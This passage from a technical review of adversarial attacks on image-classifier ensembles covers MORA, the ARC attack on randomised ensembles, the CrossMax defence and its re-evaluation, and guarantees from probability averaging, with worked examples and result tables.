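$$L_{\mathrm{MORA}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\beta\,N\Big(\sum_m \lambda_m z^{(m)}\Big) + (1-\beta)\,N(u),\; y\right), \qquad N(v) = \frac{v}{v_y - \max_{i \ne y} v_i}$$

CE is cross-entropy, including its softmax. $N$ rescales its input so that the true class leads by 1, or sets it to zero if the true class no longer leads. A lead of 1 is far too small to saturate the softmax. The program treats the weights and the divisor as constants when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the rescaling would cancel the change in the lead that the attack is meant to produce.

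An attack that stops working on members once they are fooled can stall before it fools the ensemble. Suppose three members have leads of 20, −0.1 and −0.1. With β = 1, MORA would work only on the first member. With β below 1, it also uses the ensemble's own output, so it works on the other two again.

The attack on one image runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the bound.
2. Compute every member's logits and the ensemble's output under its actual combining rule.
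3. If the ensemble's label is wrong, stop and return the image.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the MORA loss and keep only its signs.
5. Take a step whose size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero over the run, with momentum from earlier steps, and project back into the bound.
6. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times.

The standard version makes five runs, with β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The full version adds a targeted run with β = 0.5 for each of the nine wrong classes, bringing the total to at most 1,400 iterations.

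### The same networks under three rules

Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual bound. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the ensembles. PGD and Carlini-Wagner ran for 500 iterations, and the last column gives results for the full version of MORA.

| Ensemble and combining rule | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | MORA |
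|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members, probabilities | 5.98% | 7.72% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
| ADP, 3 members, vote | 9.32% | 11.84% | 6.13% | 0.29% |
| ADP, 3 members, logits | 0.87% | 2.05% | 0.22% | 0.21% |
| GAL, 8 members, probabilities | 53.39% | 52.56% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| GAL, 8 members, vote | 49.56% | 48.02% | 31.39% | 20.16% |
| GAL, 8 members, logits | 53.67% | 54.69% | 30.89% | 30.66% |
| DVERGE, 3 members, probabilities | 44.49% | 40.17% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
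| DVERGE, 3 members, vote | 31.48% | 28.00% | 24.98% | 22.91% |
| DVERGE, 3 members, logits | 37.99% | 38.60% | 36.96% | 36.84% |
| DVERGE, 8 members, probabilities | 59.13% | 58.25% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| DVERGE, 8 members, vote | 53.72% | 52.35% | 50.04% | 46.10% |
| DVERGE, 8 members, logits | 60.95% | 61.51% | 60.52% | 60.49% |

For three-member ADP, probability averaging appears about five points more robust than logit averaging under PGD. Under MORA the difference is 0.13 points, so almost all of the apparent advantage came from gradient masking.

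The AutoAttack and MORA columns give more general evidence. When the twelve ensembles averaged logits, their accuracy under MORA was at most 0.9 points lower than under AutoAttack. When the same networks averaged probabilities, the gap reached 10 points. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, a defence called PDD+DEG kept 9.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaged probabilities but 0.63% with averaged logits. Under MORA, the figures were 0.62% and 0.56%. The networks were identical, so the combining rule must have weakened AutoAttack.

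Three-member DVERGE shows the limits of using logit averaging as a control. Probability averaging scores 6.5 points higher than logit averaging under PGD, but 11.6 points lower under MORA. Some of the robustness under logit averaging therefore comes from the averaging rule and is absent from the original ensemble. *Strength in Numbers* assumes that switching to logits leaves robustness about the same, which would have been badly wrong here.

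The results for voting partly reflect how the attacks approximated the votes. Yu and colleagues replaced each vote with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the logits by ten. A logit lead of 3 becomes 30, so this substitute saturates much more easily than an ordinary softmax. The comparison doesn't include the attacks that Devvrit and colleagues had designed for votes, which might have performed closer to MORA.

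Yu and colleagues also compare each result with a "nominal" accuracy, and report overestimates of up to 41 points relative to it. They reproduced some of the nominal figures from released code and describe the rest as self-reported, but the self-reported ones don't match the defence papers. For three-member ADP the nominal figure is 29.12%, while Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% under PGD. For three-member DVERGE it is 47.42%, while Yang and colleagues had reported 37.4%. Kariyappa and Qureshi had published no white-box accuracy for GAL. Comparing different attacks on the same network is therefore safer than relying on the nominal figures.

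The trained TRS networks weren't available, so Yu and colleagues trained their own with the official code. Their three-member version was only 70% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy under PGD was 14.01%, far below the 50.5% in the TRS paper, so the low accuracies under MORA are weak evidence about the original ensemble.

### Which changes made the difference

MORA includes several general improvements to PGD, and not all of the drop in accuracy it caused came from overcoming the softmax's gradient masking. Yu and colleagues ran an ablation that added the components one at a time, which helps to separate the causes. Each row includes the changes above it.

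| Change to the attack | DVERGE 3, probabilities | GAL 8, probabilities | GAL 8, logits | DVERGE 8, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 49.59% | 54.60% | 54.64% | 57.32% |
| Momentum | 44.49% | 53.39% | 53.67% | 53.72% |
| Stop at the first success | 40.18% | 50.53% | 50.68% | 51.65% |
| Large steps that shrink | 38.09% | 37.17% | 31.37% | 51.43% |
| Use members' logits | 28.51% | 30.51% | 31.25% | 51.78% |
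| Rescale the logits | 27.42% | 29.71% | 31.28% | 54.30% |
| Weight members, drop fooled ones | 25.87% | 28.50% | 31.57% | 47.24% |
| Target each wrong class | 25.26% | 27.44% | 30.66% | 46.10% |

The second row matches the PGD column in the main comparison, so that column includes momentum. For three-member ADP with averaged probabilities, plain PGD left 8.98% accuracy, and PGD with momentum left 5.98%.

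For three-member DVERGE, using the members' logits caused the largest single drop, almost ten points. This is consistent with gradient masking by the softmax, especially since the same change had no effect when this ensemble averaged logits.

Most of the drop for eight-member GAL has a different cause. Changing the step size removed 13 points with averaged probabilities and 19 with averaged logits. The ensemble with averaged logits has no softmax inside its members, so a softmax there can't explain its drop. The original steps were also long enough to cross the allowed range, unlike those for ADP, because plain PGD took 100 steps of ε/4 in each run. The attack probably got stuck at points where small steps no longer raised the loss. Conflicting gradients could create such points, as Yu and colleagues argue, but the ablation doesn't test that directly.

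The member weights that give MORA its name contributed less than two points in each of the first two columns. They had a larger effect on voting, where they removed seven points from eight-member DVERGE. Rescaling the logits had made that attack slightly less effective. Each contribution depends on the order in which the changes are added, so a component with a small effect here might have a larger one on its own.

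### Robustness that survived

Under MORA, a much stronger attack than PGD, eight-member DVERGE with averaged probabilities kept 55.57% accuracy at ε = 0.01, only 3.6 points less than under PGD. Its accuracy under MORA fell to 16.94% at ε = 0.02 and 2.34% at ε = 0.03. At ε = 0.03, no defence in the main comparison kept even 5% under any of the three combination rules.

Adversarially trained members did much better at that bound. Yang and colleagues had combined DVERGE with adversarial training, and Yu and colleagues attacked the resulting ensembles at ε = 0.03. With three members and averaged probabilities, the nominal accuracy was 45.09%, which AutoAttack reduced to 42.70% and MORA to 42.65%. With five and eight members, MORA lowered the nominal accuracy by less than two points. Adaptive Auto Attack, another existing attack, came within 0.02 points of MORA.

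Averaging probabilities and averaging logits also gave the three-member ensemble almost the same accuracy under MORA, 42.65% and 42.63%. *Strength in Numbers* reported similarly close results for the two rules, and its members had also trained on adversarial examples. One possible reason is that such members are less certain and saturate less, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure this. Masking persisted under voting, where the same three networks had 55.35% accuracy under PGD and 38.24% under MORA.

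Yu and colleagues also note that robustness fell as these ensembles grew, from 42.65% with three members to 39.35% with eight, and suggest that larger ensembles can be harmful. Yang and colleagues had already explained more specifically that the DVERGE part of the training loss has one term for every other member, so adding members shifts the balance away from adversarial training. In their own tests, ensembles with adversarial training alone did not lose robustness as they grew, with 48.2% accuracy for three members and 48.9% for eight. Accuracy on unaltered images rose with size in both cases.

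### Is logit averaging more robust?

Defence papers had mostly averaged probabilities, but Yu and colleagues found that averaging logits was usually more robust. Under the full MORA attack at ε = 0.01, it was the most robust rule for ten of the twelve ensembles. The exceptions were the three-member ADP and GAL ensembles, which kept less than 1% accuracy under every rule. For the DVERGE ensembles, averaging logits gave accuracy 5 to 12 points higher than averaging probabilities. This advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of weak attacks, because each DVERGE ensemble with averaged logits had nearly the same accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and MORA.

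A possible explanation is that a few very confident members can keep the ensemble's prediction correct when it averages logits, but not when it averages probabilities or votes. For example, if the right label's logit leads the wrong label's by 12 in one member and trails it by 2 in two others, only logit averaging picks the right label. DVERGE might make such cases common because it is designed so that an attack on some members leaves others largely unaffected. Logit averaging also lets a few badly fooled members outweigh the rest, so its benefit depends on which case occurs more often.

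Devvrit and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for votes and logits. Their three networks, trained with different defences, kept 57.4% accuracy with a vote but 51.9% with summed logits. The weakest network often pushed the sum to the wrong class. By contrast, every ensemble that Yu and colleagues tested had members with the same architecture and training method, so their logits were probably on similar scales.

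When Devvrit and colleagues used only five defences of nearly equal robustness, the best summed-logit ensemble reached 57.9% and the best vote 59.17%, a much smaller gap. The vote's figure might also be lower under an attack like MORA, which reduced accuracy most for votes. The finding of Yu and colleagues is therefore good evidence about ensembles whose members are trained together, but it is a poor guide to combining unrelated networks.

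Later studies support parts of this account but do not repeat the comparison. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks ways of using several networks to produce transferable adversarial examples. It places attacking one network at a time above combining their logits, followed by combining probabilities and then losses. *CARE* (2024), which covers security data instead of images, also found that adaptive attacks beat ensembles more easily than standard attacks did.

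Naseem and colleagues chose logit averaging for their defense partly because they expected it to produce smoother decision boundaries. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) instead takes the median of the members' rescaled logits, so that no single member can dominate. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested only ordinary accuracy and also found that averaging logits worked best. Averaging probabilities worked worst, but rescaling each member's logits to correct its confidence narrowed the gap.

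## Randomised and multi-layer ensembles (2022–2024)

MORA gained much of its advantage over PGD by using each member's logits. But logits alone don't help if the defence combines its members in a way that misdirects the gradient. This happened with ensembles that pick one member at random, and with a defence that sorts the logits from many layers of a single network.

### Picking one member at random

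A randomised ensemble draws one member for each image, choosing member $m$ with probability $\alpha_m$, and returns that member's label. Running it costs no more than running one network, and the attacker has to settle on a perturbation without knowing which member will see it. Its accuracy on an altered image is therefore an average:

$$A(x+\delta) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \, \mathbb{1}\left[F_m(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

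where $F_m$ is the label that member $m$ gives. If two members are equally likely and the attacker fools one of them, accuracy on that image falls to 50%.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a game-theoretic case for randomised ensembles. In their model, for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Their method, boosted adversarial training, trains one network on its own adversarial examples and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

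Because the ensemble had only two members, Pinot and colleagues computed the expected loss over the random choice of member exactly, without sampling. They then ran PGD on that loss.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained an ensemble of this kind from two ResNet-20 networks, using the first about 90% of the time. PGD on the expected loss left it with 61.10% accuracy at 8/255. The results for the separate members alone show that this is too high. PGD left the first network with 45.66% accuracy and the second with 0%. An attacker can fool the first network wherever PGD can, which leaves at most 10% accuracy on those images, and fool the second on the rest, which leaves 90%. The overall accuracy is then at most $0.4566 \times 0.9 + 0.5434 \times 0.1 = 0.465$, so PGD on the expected loss overestimated the ensemble's robust accuracy by more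 than 14 percentage points.

### Attacking a classifier that doesn't exist

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the failure using linear classifiers with two classes. Let member $m$ have weights $w_m$, let $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $\lambda_m$ be the probability that the member gives to the wrong class. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is $-y\lambda_m w_m$, so the gradient of the expected loss is

$$-y \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \lambda_m w_m$$

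This gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a single linear classifier with weights $\sum_m \alpha_m \lambda_m w_m$. PGD uses only the direction, so it takes the same step it would take against that classifier, which Dbouk and Shanbhag call the auxiliary classifier. The auxiliary classifier changes from step to step as the probabilities change, and it may not resemble any member of the ensemble.

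They illustrate the problem with two equally likely members whose boundaries lie in different directions from the image. As a numerical example, suppose an attacker changes two pixels by $u$ and $v$, with a total L2 distance of at most 1. The first member then has a lead of $0.8 - u$ and the second $0.8 - v$.

| Perturbation $(u, v)$ | Lead, member 1 | Lead, member 2 | Expected loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
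| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 50% |

PGD moves diagonally between the two boundaries and reaches neither. The diagonal perturbation also has the highest expected loss of any within the bound, so extra steps and restarts only make PGD more likely to find it. Saturation is not the cause, because if the logits were ten times larger, the expected loss would be 0.33 in the first row and 1.06 in the second, and PGD could increase the loss by turning towards one member. Using the margin loss doesn't help, because the sum of the two leads is also lowest on the diagonal.

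If the bound applied to each pixel separately, the attacker could choose (1, 1) and fool both members. The members would then conflict only when they need the same pixel to move in opposite directions. Dbouk and Shanbhag use an extreme case of this, two members with exactly opposite weights, to prove that PGD on the expected loss is "inconsistent", meaning that it can fail to fool any member even though an allowed perturbation would fool one. When both leads are equal at the starting point, the gradients cancel and PGD never moves.

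In the earlier Bayesian example with leads of $3 \pm 100t$, the same cancellation reflected real robustness, because the ensemble averaged probabilities. An ensemble that picks one of the two members at random is wrong half the time once $t$ passes 0.03 in either direction, so for that ensemble the cancellation is gradient masking. The proof holds only if PGD starts exactly where the gradients cancel, and a random start would almost always miss that point. The picture of two boundaries therefore better explains the failures on real networks.

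### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC, for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers", which works on one member at a time.

1. Take the members in order, starting with the one the defence uses most.
2. Treat the member as linear near the current image, and find the shortest way across its nearest class boundary.
3. Add a move in that direction to the perturbation built up so far. Make the move long enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach, then scale the total to the allowed step size.
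4. Compute the ensemble's accuracy on the result, and keep the new perturbation only if accuracy has not risen.
5. After the last member, project back into the bound and start again from step 1.

Because step 4 uses accuracy instead of a loss, ARC would not choose the diagonal perturbation in the example. It first moves to (1, 0), which fools the first member. It then tries roughly (0.24, 0.97), which fools the second member but not the first. Both perturbations give 50% accuracy, the lowest possible within the bound. For linear members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always fools at least one member if that is possible, although it may not find the most damaging perturbation.

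The table shows their results for boosted adversarial training. The bound is 8/255, except for ImageNet, where it is 4/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | First network alone, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
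| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are less robust than the first network alone. Their comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses a weaker attack on the single network than on the ensemble. Under ARC, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 has 42.36% accuracy, so the ensemble is less than two points worse, not five. On SVHN, the first network has 49.01% accuracy under ARC, which is lower than the ensemble's 52.01%. But attacking the two SVHN members separately, as in the calculation above, would leave the ensemble with at most about 49.2%. ARC therefore missed some perturbations on SVHN, so its results are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

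Random starts and restarts did not make PGD more effective. Adding a random start raised the CIFAR-10 ensemble's measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and ten restarts raised it to 62.95%. This fits the two-boundary picture, in which the perturbation with the highest expected loss can be one that fools none of the networks. Versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack that averaged the members' margins or logits also did much worse than ARC. When the defence used the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking that network alone worked better than any of the attacks on averages.

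The same problem affected ensembles whose members had been trained to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three DVERGE networks and picked among them at random. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another member, so attacking a single member would leave the ensemble with about 58%. PGD on the expected loss reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so many images had perturbations that fooled several members at once. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller for networks given ordinary adversarial training. Choosing at random among eight of these networks raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points over using one.

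A later theorem states when randomisation between two networks can help. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the share of images on which an attacker can fool each network. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. A random mixture beats the better network if and only if

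$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When this holds, the best mixture uses each network half the time. Otherwise the defender should always use the more robust one. A 90/10 mixture can therefore never be the only best choice, although the search with PGD had suggested that it was. The condition is also hard to meet when one network has no robustness. With the CIFAR-10 figures of $\eta_1 = 0.54$ and $\eta_2 = 1$, $q$ would have to exceed 0.46, so for about 85% of the images on which the first network is vulnerable, no single perturbation could fool both networks. The 2023 paper also proposes BARRE, a training method meant to make the members equally robust, and reports about the same robustness as adversarial training with less computation.

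### When black-box attacks fail too

If gradients are unreliable, an evaluator can try a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found that combining gradient masking with random selection of an ensemble member can defeat such an attack.

Boytsov and colleagues observed gradient masking after they put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. The denoiser hardly changes the image. The masking is surprising because the denoiser is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. When they traced the gradients, they found no numerical faults, and at most 30% of the entries were smaller than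 0.01. So neither saturation nor rounding explains the masking, and Boytsov and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The Square attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that raise the loss. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with gradients that skip the denoiser.

| Classifier | Unaltered | PGD | Square attack | PGD, denoiser skipped |
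|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three, with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

For a single network, the black-box check showed that the denoiser had added no robustness. But a random choice among three undefended networks kept 76% accuracy under Square, a black-box attack, although PGD, a gradient attack, broke it easily. This is probably because Square compares the loss before and after each change to the image. If a different network is used each time, the comparison may reflect the change of network more than the change to the image. When an ensemble combines random choice with denoisers, the random choice defeats the black-box attack and the denoisers defeat the gradient attack, so an evaluator who runs both can still miss nearly every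 adversarial example.

The most misleading result came from an ensemble whose members had some real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained three classifiers at 2/255, added denoisers, and attacked the resulting classifiers at 8/255. The randomised ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and the Square attack together. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 18.2% by computing adversarial examples on the classifiers without their denoisers and applying them to the full ensemble. Both figures come from 500 images, with margins of error of 2.5 and 3.6 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

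Gradient attacks left the corresponding single network with 92.4% accuracy. Adding the black-box Square attack reduced this to 41.0%, which is strong evidence of masking, but the adaptive attack then reduced it to 15.2%. A black-box attack can therefore expose masking and still greatly overstate the remaining robustness. A failed black-box attack provides very little evidence about a randomised defence unless the evaluator first shows that the attack works on a similar defence known to be weak.

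AutoAttack works on some randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also tested three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no denoisers. With training at 2/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choice. The members averaged about the same, 30%, when attacked individually with PGD. Dbouk and Shanbhag had likewise found that averaging worked fairly well when every member was adversarially trained.

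### Sorting the logits from many layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that builds an ensemble from a single network. The defence copies the image at four resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts to each copy, and stacks the copies as one input. The ensemble's members are linear classifiers, each of which predicts the class from a different one of several layers in the network.

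The design relies on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's observation that when they attacked a network's final output, most of the earlier layers still recognised the original class. An attack on the early, middle or late layers also tended not to affect the other groups. As with DVERGE, however, an attacker can still target all the members together.

CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers, is meant to stop any one layer from dominating. It borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid can't set the price. With $z_i^{(l)}$ as the logit for class $i$ from layer $l$, it works as follows.

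1. In each layer, subtract the largest logit from all the others, which gives $a_{l,i} = z_i^{(l)} - \max_j z_j^{(l)}$. Each layer's favourite class now scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract its best score in any layer, which gives $b_{l,i} = a_{l,i} - \max_{l'} a_{l',i}$.
3. For each class, take the $k$-th highest of its scores $b_{l,i}$. The class with the highest result is the label.

The released code uses $k = 3$ for layers, while the paper uses the median for separate networks of equal quality. The example below applies the median to three members, one of which an attacker has badly fooled.

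| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, member 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Logits, member 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Logits, member 3 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average of the logits | 1 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Scores after step 1 | 0, 0, −10 | −2, −3, 0 | −4, −5, −6 |
| Scores after step 2 | 0, 0, −10 | −2, −3, 0 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Averaging the logits gives dog, because the fooled member outweighs the other two. CrossMax gives cat, so the rule does what its designers intended.

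The same subtraction can hide an attacker's progress. Suppose the attacker aims for truck and raises its logit by the same amount in every member. The second step subtracts this increase again, so cat stays ahead of truck by 1 until the increase reaches 4 and truck becomes the first member's top class. The gap then closes by the time the increase reaches 4.5. For almost 90% of the required increase, the ensemble's output shows no sign that the attack is working, whereas truck's average logit would have risen steadily from the start. The same flat-then-steep curve made probabilities a poor objective for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but here it arises without softmax.

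### The evidence from interpretable images

*Ensemble everything everywhere* reported 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, at 8/255. It combined three of the multi-layer ensembles to get these results, without adversarial training. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.71% and 42.67% on the two datasets.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offered the appearance of the attacks as evidence. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise, but when they started from a plain grey image and followed their model's gradient towards a class, they obtained recognisable pictures, such as an apple. Attacks that began with a photograph made changes a person could understand. One divided a pear into two apples, and another used a white cloud as the snow on a mountain. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness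 Hypothesis", which states that a model whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust.

This was a reasonable argument against gradient masking, since a useless gradient would be unlikely to produce a recognisable apple. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, call it perhaps the most convincing reason to expect this defence to hold. But the pictures needed very large perturbations, up to 128/255 for the photographs. They show that the gradient is informative at that scale, but not that following it leads to adversarial perturbations within 8/255. Many of the pictures also seem to come from the multi-resolution network alone, without CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues add that interpretable gradients don't make a model robust, although robust models often have them.

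Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for masking by testing CrossMax with each subtraction removed and with the two in reverse order. For ten separate networks at 4/255, the full rule kept 22% accuracy and no other version kept more than 4%. After a similar test on a multi-layer ensemble, they judged accidental masking very unlikely. These results don't rule out masking, because the version that hides the gradient best would also have the highest measured accuracy.

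### Removing CrossMax from the attack

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and confirmed the reported robustness, with AutoAttack leaving 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then looked for signs of gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. Fixing the random noise made the plot much smoother but left a large dip where an attack could get stuck. The original attack also scored only 60% on a test of whether an attack can find adversarial examples deliberately built into a classifier.

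They strengthened the attack in stages, with each row of the table adding to the one before, except that PGD replaces AutoAttack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from the average of the layers' logits | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
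| Final refinements, corrected | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The second change to the attack is the most informative. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average while computing adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the complete defence. This lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Because the complete defence still classified the examples, the drop shows that CrossMax had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that existed. The third change handles the defence's randomness.

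Other causes mattered too. On CIFAR-100, 500 steps of plain PGD lowered accuracy by 13 points more than AutoAttack did, a slightly larger drop than the one from bypassing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues think the extra steps helped the attack cope with the noise. The test used only 100 images per dataset, so differences of a few points between stages could be chance, but the overall fall is far too large for that. Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein described a similar attack in a public comment at about the same time.

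### The attackers' own mistake

The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported even lower accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce these figures and found an error in the attackers' code.

The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round correctly limited every pixel's change to 8/255, but measured it from the image the previous round had produced instead of the original. A pixel that began at 0.500 could therefore reach 0.531 in the first round and 0.563 in the second. Fort measured maximum changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed a change of 160/255, and sixteen would have been enough to turn any image into a plain grey square.

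Jie Zhang, the paper's first author, confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. In the corrected version, accuracy is 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. Counting an image as misclassified if either of two attacks succeeds lowers these figures only to 10.9% and 13.6%. The results up to the averaging over noise are the same in both versions, so the error affected the end of the attack. The earlier steps alone had removed more than half of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

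Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness. He ran his own correctly bounded attack on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers, and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The original paper had reported 46.29% for a multi-layer ensemble on that dataset. Fort's result is preliminary, and a better attack could lower it, but random guessing would be right on only 1% of CIFAR-100 images, so the defence may well have some real robustness there. The 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

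Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defence. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same ones as the model. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's answer is arguably not a mistake. But two images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens. If such attacks were excluded for this defence, they would also have to be excluded for the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, which are tested under the same perturbation bound.

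## Where averaging probabilities keeps real robustness (2023–2026)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax so that no single layer could dominate, and the rule hid the gradient as a side effect. Ordinary probability averaging also limits each member's influence. In one kind of two-member ensemble, whose designers expect one member to fail under attack, that limit leads to a guarantee against every attack within the bound. The guarantee follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on an attack having failed.

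### A mixture with one fragile member

Adversarial training usually costs accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, one of the most robust networks of 2023 classified 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and kept 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary network reached 91.38% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Bai and colleagues wanted to get most of the benefit of both without training anything new, so they mixed the probabilities of an accurate network $g$ and a robust network $h$:

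$$\bar p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

The classifier returns $\log \bar p_i$, so that attack software written for logits works on it.

They also tried mixing the two networks' logits, but under ten-step PGD, mixing probabilities gave a better trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, found the same with other architectures and with perturbations bounded in L2 distance. Ten-step PGD is a weak test, though, and the arithmetic argument is more convincing.

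### What the fragile network cannot do

Let $y$ be the class that the robust network prefers. At an altered image, the mixture favours $y$ over another class $i$ by

$$(1-\alpha)(g_y - g_i) + \alpha(h_y - h_i)$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $g_y - g_i$ can't be lower than −1, however badly the attacker has fooled the accurate network. The mixture therefore keeps the label $y$ whenever

$$h_y - h_i \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

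with a tie possible at exact equality. If this holds at every point within the perturbation bound, no attack on the accurate network can change the label.

For α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In the table, the attacker has made the accurate network assign a probability of 1 to "dog" for an image of a cat.

| Robust network: cat, dog, truck | Margin | Mixture, cat | Mixture, dog | Label |
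|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.40 | cat |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | tie |
| 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.48 | dog |

If α is below one half, the required margin is greater than 1, which no network can have. The condition also can't be weakened without assuming something about the accurate network, since the last row shows what can happen when the margin is too small.

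The guarantee preserves the robust network's label, right or wrong. It also needs the margin throughout the allowed region, so a large margin at the original image isn't enough. One way to bridge that gap is to bound how quickly the robust network's probabilities can change. If each changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the margin shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit, and the label is safe within a distance of

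$$\frac{1}{2L}\left(h_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x) - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

Averaging logits gives no comparable bound. Suppose there are two classes and the robust network gives the true class a logit lead of 3, or a probability of 0.953. With α = 0.8, the mixture of logits gives the wrong label once the accurate network's lead drops below −12. That lead has no lower limit, so an attacker could push it to −20 or −200. The mixture of probabilities still gives the true class a probability of at least 0.76.

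The same arithmetic applies to ordinary ensembles if we treat the members that are still right as the robust part. In an equally weighted ensemble of eight, one completely fooled member can't change the label if the other seven have an average margin above 1/7, or about 0.14. With three such members, the other five need an average margin above 0.6. This fits what Yu and colleagues observed: when the ensemble averaged probabilities, fooling three of eight members was often enough to change the label.

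### The margins of real networks

Bai and colleagues measured these margins for a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust network kept 44.17% accuracy under 20-step PGD. On the images it still classified correctly, its mean margin was 0.768 and its median was 0.933, so most margins were well above the 0.25 needed at α = 0.8.

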